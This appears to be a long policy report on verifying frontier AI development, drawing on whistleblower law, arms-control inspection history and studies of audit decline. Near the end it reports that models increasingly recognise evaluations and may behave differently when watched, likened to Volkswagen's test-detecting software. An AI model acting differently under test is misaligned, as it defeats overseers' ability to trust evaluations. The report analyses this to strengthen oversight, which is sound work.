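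| EU Whistleblower Directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, reported internally or to authorities, and to the public as a last resort | Little help to staff employed outside the EU |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, so an engineer in California who reported the missing dataset would probably have to rely on the general labour code instead. Leaving a dataset out of the summary that AB 2013 requires may break state law without endangering anyone. SB 53 does require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

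American employees have weaker protection when they report to European regulators. An engineer in California could use the AI Office's anonymous inbox to report that their employer's EU training summary was incomplete. If the employer found out, the engineer would have to rely on American law to keep the job, and California's code covers only breaches of American rules. Most frontier developers train their models from the United States, so this gap often affects the employees who know most about an incomplete EU summary.

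The American laws in the table protect reports to public authorities and to people inside the company. None clearly covers a conversation with METR or Apollo, which are private organisations. An employee who talks to an embedded evaluator therefore depends for protection mainly on the evaluator's contract with the developer, which the developer helped to write. Legislators could close this gap by also protecting reports to approved evaluators.

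The laws in the table also pay no rewards. The SEC might pay for a tip that a developer had misled investors about its training, but most false claims about data or tests would not be securities fraud.

### What a verifier can infer from silence

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has carried out a hidden training run. If k people would know about it and each would report it with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that nobody reports it is (1 − r)^k. Hearing nothing should then change the verifier's estimate as follows:

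chance of a hidden run after silence = 0.1 × (1 − r)^k ÷ (0.1 × (1 − r)^k + 0.9)

| People who would know | Each reports with probability 2% | Each reports with probability 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 3.9% |

Silence is therefore almost worthless as evidence about a small dataset handled by five people, but it could be informative about a large run involving 200. The table also shows how fear weakens this evidence. If a dismissal makes each person a quarter as likely to report, the verifier needs about four times as many potential witnesses to draw the same conclusion.

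Nobody knows the value of r at an AI developer. It can't be estimated from the fraud study, because the sample includes only frauds that came to light. Employees also don't decide independently whether to speak, since the same confidentiality agreement or threat can silence all of them. If there were a 30% chance that nobody would speak, however many people knew, the verifier's estimate could never fall below about 3.2%. The chance of complete silence could be far higher in a secret state project, where a government might treat a report to foreign inspectors as espionage.

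Reuters reported that developers often disclosed the incidents of 2026 weeks or months late. A verifier who took the absence of leaks in the meantime as evidence that nothing had happened would have been wrong. There may also be fewer potential witnesses as developers use AI to do more of the work of building models, because a training run that AI agents set up and supervise needs fewer people.

A verifier can learn more by interviewing employees than by waiting for them to come forward. Employees can keep a training run hidden by saying nothing, but to deny it in an interview they would have to lie, and some people who would stay silent will refuse to lie. Interviews work best if the verifier chooses the interviewees, for example by drawing names at random from the payroll of the teams that run the clusters. Apollo, however, has to choose from the people OpenAI has approved.

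## What do nuclear, missile and chemical inspections show?

Nuclear, missile and chemical inspectors were much better at confirming what governments had declared than at finding what they had hidden. Arguments over whom inspectors may meet and where they may go are much older than AI. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has inspected nuclear sites since the 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union opened missile bases and factories to each other's inspectors in 1988, and international inspectors began visiting private chemical plants in 1997.

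### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared how many missiles it had and where it kept them. In the summer of 1988, inspectors visited the declared sites and counted the missiles, which gave both sides an agreed baseline. They then watched the missiles being destroyed. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692, of which 1,846 were Soviet.

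Each side could also visit declared sites at short notice 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 times for the next five and 10 times for the last five. This allowed each side 185 visits over 13 years.

Visits were not enough at a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked very similar. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived near the plant and watched its gate around the clock. They could measure any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, X-ray the missile canisters and have eight canisters a year opened, all without having to see the production line. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah on the same terms.

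The counts largely matched the declarations. But in 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had supplied them and had not mentioned them in the negotiations. Inspectors could visit only declared sites, so they had not found the missiles.

The right to inspect expired in 2001, so neither side could send inspectors to settle the question when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a cruise missile beyond the 500-kilometre limit. Russia denied it and later gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign officials, but American officials did not attend, and the United States left the treaty that August.

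### New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, covered long-range nuclear weapons from 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). Twice a year, the two countries exchanged a database listing the location and unique number of every missile, launcher and bomber. Between exchanges, they notified each other of changes, such as a missile leaving a base for repair. By early 2023, they had sent more than 25,000 notifications.

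Each side could make 18 inspections a year. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the hosts first told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front section, keeping the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. As in the replay of a training run, the hosts had to commit to their figures before they knew which figure the inspectors would check.

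The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia refused to let them restart. It argued that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working in the United States. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the data exchange stopped, although Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits. Without inspections, the promise was hard to check. In early 2025 the US State Department could say only that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024.

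New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had called it a "badly negotiated deal" that was "being grossly violated", the Kyiv Independent reported. He also turned down Putin's offer to keep observing its limits (Arms Control Association, *A New START, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. By December there were still no negotiations on a replacement.

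### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

In the 1980s Iraq declared its research reactors and their fuel to the IAEA, most of it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors came about every six months, counted the fuel and correctly found none missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was building uranium enrichment plants at undeclared sites and doing secret work in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

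After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June they photographed lorries driving away with enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The inspectors later learned that in 1990 Iraq had started a crash programme to make a bomb from nuclear fuel it had declared to inspectors. Visits were six months apart, so Iraq could have made considerable progress towards a bomb before anyone counted the fuel again.

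The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and can wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work. The state can arrange managed access to protect commercial secrets.

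The IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states have brought it into force. Iran stopped applying it in 2021, then suspended all cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for inspecting private companies. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), monitored the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, which ended in 2023. It also inspects commercial plants whose products or equipment could serve a weapons programme. Roughly 5,000 plants were open to these inspections before the pandemic, and the OPCW carried out about 240 a year, or one per plant every 20 years on average. Plants that handle the most sensitive chemicals get more frequent visits.

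Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an ordinary chemical plant gets five days' notice of an inspection, which lasts up to 24 hours. Inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of banned chemicals. The company can cover equipment and limit access to its records. Inspectors have mostly found paperwork errors. American chemical companies supported the convention, helped governments draft its rules and hosted trial inspections before it was finished.

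The serious violations came to light in other ways. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave them up, but UN and OPCW investigators found that its forces used sarin in 2017. In 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Novichok nerve agent, six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

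The convention provides challenge inspections for such suspicions. Any member can ask the OPCW to search any place in another member state, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Yet no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources and could face a retaliatory request. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state would claim that they had cleared it.

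### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a huge secret weapons programme, which Western governments came to understand mainly through two scientists who defected.

Negotiators spent six years on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, routine visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would do little to expose cheating and would put military and business secrets at risk. Drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. Their secrets are easier to steal than a chemical maker's, because a few cells on a glove may be enough to grow a copy of a production strain. Some companies had already been inspected, including Pfizer, whose plants Russian experts visited in 1994 under a separate arrangement between Russia,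 Britain and the United States.

Besides putting trade secrets at risk, inspections could miss weapons work. A tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and its owner can clean it within hours, so the American complaint about weak verification was partly justified. But the chemical industry had faced a similar conflict and chosen to help write the rules. A draft that companies had tested in their own plants might have had a better chance of being adopted.

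### How inspectors lose access

Few of these agreements gave inspectors a usable way to look beyond declared sites.

| Agreement | Access beyond declared sites | Use |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | None; the United States proposed visits anywhere, then withdrew the idea to protect its own secret sites | None |
| New START | None | None |
| IAEA agreements before 1997 | Special inspections | Romania invited one in 1992; North Korea refused one in 1993 |
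| Additional Protocol | Short-notice visits | Regular |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Challenge inspections | No request by 2025 |

The Additional Protocol works better partly because its visits are ordinary, so an inspector can ask to see another building without accusing anyone. No one has ever requested a challenge inspection, and each year that passes makes the first request harder because it would be a diplomatic crisis. The IAEA's special inspections also became harder to request after North Korea refused one. If an AI agreement includes a right to inspect undeclared data centres, the parties should probably use it several times in the first year, at sites where nobody suspects anything.

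Unrelated disputes have ended inspectors' access faster than cheating has. American officials believed that Russia had begun testing its banned cruise missile in the late 2000s, but the INF Treaty lasted another decade. New START inspections never resumed after the invasion of Ukraine, although no inspector had reported a major breach. These are only a few cases, and Iraq shows that cheating can also go unpunished because nobody notices it. But an AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same danger, because a crisis over Taiwan could end inspections within a week.

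### Are chips like warheads?

Inspectors can count both chips and nuclear equipment, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that chips may even be easier to control. Each dual-use item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

Models are much less like warheads because they are easy to copy. Inspectors who watched a missile burn knew it was gone, but a developer could delete a checkpoint in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. An agreement can therefore limit new training, which needs chips, far more reliably than it can take away existing models.

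A limit on training also loses its meaning over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. The example run in the earlier sections would use 24 times as much compute as the ban allows. The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22.

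A cap of 1,550 warheads meant much the same in 2026 as in 2011, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would become looser over time, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Missile inspections offer little guidance for this, because inspectors tracked missiles by checking serial numbers and watching factory gates, and neither method works for ideas.

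A law covering "research that advances towards superintelligence" would also be harder to apply. The INF Treaty used a single number, and the two sides still spent five years disputing whether one missile exceeded it. This law's wording would cause many more disputes. The chemical treaty is a partial precedent because it bans most toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so the same substance can be legal in a factory and illegal in a shell. But its inspectors can at least take a sample and identify the substance.

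Most frontier data centres belong to companies, so inspections of chemical plants are a better guide than inspections of missile bases. But a chemical inspector can test for nerve agent without learning how the company makes its paint. An AI inspector who examines weights is handling the product itself, like an inspector who examines a drug company's bacterial strain, so AI developers might react more as the drug companies did. The meters and sealed rooms described earlier are attempts to avoid this problem.

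### An "IAEA for AI"?

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Belfield describes how one could develop, starting with national AI safety institutes testing models together. An international agency would then set common safeguards, monitor compliance, and finally try audits and inspections of data centres. National regulators would supervise their own companies, and the agency would check that the national systems worked.

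States would join to get the most advanced chips, which a companion treaty would allow only countries that met the agency's standards to import. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) similarly offers civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. A permanent inspectorate would also develop skills that most governments lack, and a state might admit its staff more readily than a rival's intelligence officers.

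The IAEA is a poor model for AI in one important respect, because in the five countries that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons, it inspects only what those countries volunteer. It has never counted American or Russian warheads under the treaties between them, because the two countries did that themselves. An AI agency built the same way could inspect everyone except the United States and China, which train most of the leading models.

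The chip bargain may not last either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is developing its own chips and has ordered few of the H200s that American rules allow it to buy, though he thinks it is probably many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The United States, which is holding back chips to keep its lead, tightened its restrictions again on 16 November. A country that cannot buy the chips whatever it does has no reason to accept inspections in exchange for them. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers could train across scattered sites.

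Another problem is how slowly inspection systems develop. The IAEA opened in 1957 but got its model agreement for finding undeclared activities only 40 years later, after undeclared nuclear work in Iraq had shown the need for it. Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes might take years or decades to set up, while the computation used for frontier training has been doubling about every six months.

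New START is probably the better model for the two leading countries, because each side would send its own inspectors and neither would have to trust an agency. Scher and colleagues lean toward this model. In the agreement they propose, the United States and China would initially run the executive council, and each could do its own verification. An international agency could still be useful for the many other countries that own large clusters.

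Even a two-sided treaty needs both sides to want it. China has just over 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Beijing refuses limits until the other two make substantial cuts. China could likewise object to an AI freeze that left it behind. The United States has the opposite objection, and Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the US lead. They also list drawbacks such as leaked secrets, costs to industry, lost benefits from better AI and some risk of authoritarian misuse, and say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

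### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House both describe these two steps, but neither mentions inspections or an exchange of training records.

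It is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). In the United States, only individual states have such rules so far. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a notification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

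Before travelling to China in November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

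The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, 25 years before the first INF inspections. It may help in an emergency, but it gives neither side a way to check what the other reports. It could be more useful if the two governments also used it for routine notifications, like those the United States and Russia exchanged under New START, so that a missing message would be noticeable.

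*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, called for tools to pace AI development. Governments could build and test some of those tools before agreeing on any limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty capping the size of underground nuclear tests, then argued for years about how to measure them. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar trial by fitting power meters to one commercial data centre in each country and seeing whether they could use the readings to tell training from ordinary customer use.

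## How do audits turn into routine?

An audit has become routine when auditors still arrive on schedule and write their reports but are less likely than before to find violations. One reason, described earlier, comes from game theory, which predicts that inspectors gain little by looking hard once violations are rare. Studies of garages, restaurants and factories point to other reasons and quantify them. Investigations of an airliner and a space shuttle suggest further reasons, but investigators chose those cases because people had died, so hindsight may have shaped what they saw.

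### Inspectors who compete for customers

In New York State, licensed private garages test cars for excess emissions. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can attract customers by letting their cars pass but not by charging less. Most garages also sell repairs, and a regular customer is worth far more than the test fee. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013) that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

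A study of 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this means that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth competitor.

Garages were not located at random, so areas with many of them might simply have had cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's model, age and mileage, then looked for cases where competition should make no difference. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages, did not benefit from competition either. Competition mattered mainly for cars from before the 2001 model year, whose test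 is easier to cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, and the rules let older cars pass with two incomplete self-checks but newer cars with only one. It is hard to think of a difference between neighbourhoods that would explain all of these results, so they are fairly strong evidence that competition caused the leniency.

In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Stricter limits may not help much either. Pierce and Snyder report in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Owners are unlikely to have repaired so many cars that quickly, which suggests that inspectors passed some that should have failed.

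A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* found that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and to have lower injury rates, so competition does not corrupt companies in general. The trouble with car inspections is that the person paying wants a pass, while an honest test benefits everyone else who breathes the air.

### Familiarity and fatigue

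Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses one large auditing company's records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. The average audit found 6.5 violations, such as blocked exits or underpaid staff. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations.

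The 4% difference is probably an effect of familiarity, and not of factories improving after an audit. Second visits found fewer problems in general, but Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself and allowed separately for the number of earlier audits. The auditing company also said that it assigned staff mainly by language and availability, not by how bad it expected a factory to be. The data cannot show whether returning auditors overlooked problems, trusted the managers more or stopped reporting trivial faults.

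Who paid for an audit affected its findings more than who carried it out. Audits paid for by the supplier or its agent found 8% fewer violations than those paid for by the brand. The brand nearly always decided who would pay, so factories with something to hide could not normally choose to pay for their own audits. Training increased the number of violations reported. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses would report about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.

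Inspectors also get tired. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied 12,017 food-safety visits by 86 inspectors to 3,399 establishments in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. They mainly compared visits by the same inspector to the same kitchen on different days, so those results can't be due to some inspectors being stricter or some kitchens being dirtier than others.

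Ibanez and Toffel report in the supplement to their paper that inspectors cited 3.73% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, or about 14% fewer after four hours. Inspectors also cited 5% fewer when a visit was likely to run past the end of their shift, mostly because they finished it faster. The end-of-shift effect appeared only for less serious violations, but fatigue seems to have reduced citations of dangerous ones as well.

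Ibanez and Toffel used each kitchen's previous results to check whether inspectors had saved the cleanest kitchens for the afternoon. They found almost no sign of this, and the slight pattern they did find was in the opposite direction. Their study is observational, but the comparison is about as close to an experiment as ordinary inspection records allow.

Inspectors also cited about 1.7% more violations at an establishment for each violation they had cited at the previous one. A long series of clean visits could therefore make even honest, rested inspectors less alert. Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if their schedules had no effect and the extra alertness after a bad visit doubled.

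### Checking the paperwork

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described a different kind of decline in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread through British hospitals, universities and local government during the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors could not judge whether a surgeon operated well or a lecturer taught well, so they checked whether the hospital or university had a system for judging it. Power called this "the control of control". The organisation learns to produce records that show a working system, and the auditor approves the records. In some organisations this has little effect on the real work, but in others staff change the work to make it easier to audit, for example by concentrating on whatever the forms measure.

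Power argues from examples in his book and did not measure how often this happens. Checking the system rather than every record can be sensible, since an auditor could not test every transaction at a bank. But the approach fails when nobody tests whether the system produces true records.

Two factory disasters show different ways audits can turn into routine. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Short and colleagues point out that these exits and windows clearly violated the standard. The auditors either did not see the exits as they normally were or did not report them.

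In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. The owner had added upper floors without proper permission. Auditors had visited factories in the building under the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a code used by European retailers. The scheme's organisers said afterwards that its audits covered working conditions, and that engineers and the local authorities were responsible for judging the structure. An auditor could therefore have completed the checklist honestly while workers remained in a building that was about to collapse.

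In Pakistan the audit failed to verify something it was supposed to check, while in Bangladesh the greatest danger was outside the audit's scope. The two disasters don't show how common such failures are, because there is no comparable record of the certified factories that did not burn or collapse.

A similar problem could arise with AI if auditors checked only that a developer had followed the safety framework it wrote for itself.

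### When the company does the inspector's work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long allowed employees of manufacturers to do some of the checking on its behalf. Since 2009 Boeing has managed these employees through its own unit. In its September 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX, a committee of the House of Representatives put the unit at about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised them had about 45.

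The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the MAX programme went on. It initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and by the end it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move part of the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The House committee found that key FAA officials did not know about this change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

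Boeing had also surveyed the employees who checked its aircraft for the FAA in 2016. Of those who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees were supposed to act for the regulator, but Boeing paid them and made decisions about their careers.

There are serious arguments for delegation. The FAA could hardly employ enough specialists to check every part of a modern airliner, and American airlines had an excellent safety record for years while manufacturers did much of the checking. Congress kept the system when it reformed certification in December 2020, though it gave the FAA more control over who may act on its behalf. The investigators could trace particular decisions through internal documents, but they had no similar aircraft certified without delegation for comparison. They also did not investigate programmes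 that faced the same pressures and produced a safe aircraft. Their evidence shows how information about MCAS failed to reach the regulator, but it is much weaker evidence for how much delegation raises the risk of a crash.

### Exceptions that become normal

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known about O-ring damage since the second shuttle flight in 1981.

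In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used documents and interviews to reconstruct how engineers made decisions about the shuttle's O-rings. The original design allowed no damage to the O-rings. When some appeared, engineers studied it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and recorded their reasons. The next flight with similar damage looked normal to them because they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. When later damage was slightly worse, they only had to broaden their justification slightly. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*.

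Vaughan argues that people mostly followed the rules and that each decision seemed reasonable to those who made it, whereas in the popular account managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Her account is more worrying for an auditor, who would have found a signed technical justification for every exception. The pattern was visible only when flights were compared. All four of the coldest launches before Challenger had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the many warmer ones, but on the night before the disaster nobody put the damaged and undamaged flights together in one chart.

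Vaughan was aware of the danger of hindsight and tried to establish what people had known at each date, but she studied only one organisation and already knew the outcome. Engineers on successful projects also accept minor anomalies, and they are often right to do so.

### Does AI show the same signs?

Outside testing of frontier models has existed for only about four years, a short time in which to detect a decline. Three developments could be early signs of one.

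In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A new version with a weaker promise took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense when competitors were moving so quickly. This is a reasonable argument about safety, but an honest garage in New York could make the same argument about the lenient garage across the road.

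The new policy also added duties, including a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk. Anthropic made the change openly, whereas the decisions about the O-rings were buried in technical reviews. But the old promise was easier to verify, because an outsider could in principle check whether safeguards were in place and whether training had stopped. Under the new policy, the outsider would also need to know how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic was, which depends on information that other companies keep secret.

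In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing time, giving some staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that they discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Outside testers were still under time pressure in autumn 2026. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five working days to assess GPT-6 Astra before release. It narrowed its work to fit, then got only four days, NPR reported. The AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also tests AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release and that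 he expects this to get worse.

Automation makes some tests much faster, so a shorter period is not necessarily worse. But SecureBio had to leave things out, which suggests that efficiency did not make up for the lost time in this case. These reports also come from individual evaluators and cover different models, and other evaluators have had more than 20 working days.

Evaluators have little leverage over the companies they assess. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". Even METR, which works without a fee, has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies because it needs access to their unreleased models. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists further ties, such as evaluators who own shares in a developer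 or later take a job there. It compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts.

The comparison with garages is imperfect because a car owner only wants a certificate, while a developer may want a report that convinces sceptical customers and governments. For that, it needs an evaluator with a reputation for strictness. This incentive is probably strongest when readers can tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one. At present they often cannot, because developers may explain little about how an evaluator reached its results in system cards, the reports they publish with new models.

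Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate them when the models think someone is watching. A test that a model recognises is like an inspection announced in advance. Its results may improve year after year while the model's behaviour outside the test stays the same.

The car industry has had a cruder version of this problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had discovered the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model can learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it. AI developers have good reason to want the problem solved, because it misleads them too.

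Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is less pessimistic than Selsam about what evaluations can show. He told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on a task to pursue goals that extend far beyond it. If he is right, models that recognise tests make results less reliable but are not yet hiding long-term plans.

### Erosion or revision?

This record can also be read more favourably. Developers and evaluators are inventing a new kind of inspection, and early rules usually need changing. A company that made a promise in 2023 could not have known what its competitors or models would look like in 2026. Some of the bad news is also known only because checking has improved. SecureBio disclosed its four days on a form that follows the AEF-1 standard, and without such a form the public might never have learned of them.

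If the checks are eroding, we would expect most changes to make things easier for the developer, without evidence that the risk has fallen. If developers are instead revising immature arrangements, we would expect some changes to also make things harder for them.

So far, changes have gone in both directions. Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause, and some evaluators have very little time before a release. But outsiders are starting to see training records that no developer showed them in 2023, even though OpenAI's November terms fell short of its September pledge. Some evaluators can also say more about redactions than they could in the summer. The case that audits are eroding is therefore strongest for testing just before release, when commercial pressure against delay is greatest. For embedded evaluation, it is too early to tell because most of the pilots have barely begun.

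### Warning signs

Outsiders can watch for five signs that checks are becoming routine. Each of them can also have an innocent cause.

| Sign | What to compare over time | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking access | Working days, records and interviews per assessment | Better tools do the same work faster |
| Predictable visits | Share of checks whose date and subject the developer knew beforehand | Secure access takes time to prepare |
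| No adverse findings | Number and seriousness of problems per assessment | The developer has fixed its problems |
| Unexplained redactions | Share of removed passages for which the report gives a reason | A weakness is still open to attack |
| Rewritten criteria | Changes that loosen a rule and changes that tighten it | The old rule measured the wrong thing |

*Access* is the easiest to track if evaluators publish the terms they accepted. But total days of access can mislead, because an evaluator that gets twice as many days to examine a system three times as complex has less time relative to the system's complexity.

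Predictability may matter less than people expect for some violations. In the factory study, unannounced audits found only 0.2 more violations on average than announced ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Surprise should matter more for AI training, because a developer can move a file or stop a job in minutes, while a factory can't rebuild its fire exits in a week. Pre-release tests are predictable because the developer sets the date.

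Readers can tell whether a run of clean reports is suspicious only if they know how often a competent evaluator normally finds something. If half of all careful assessments uncover a serious weakness, six clean reports in a row would happen by luck only once in 64 times. A run like that would probably mean that the developer has become much safer or that the evaluators have stopped looking properly. The summer's test of OpenAI's monitoring system found several weaknesses in the system, which suggests that the evaluators were looking properly.

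Readers can judge a redacted report better by whether the evaluator is allowed to explain the redactions than by how much was removed. A report missing 20 pages, with an independent statement that they contain only attack instructions, is more trustworthy than one missing a single page with no explanation.

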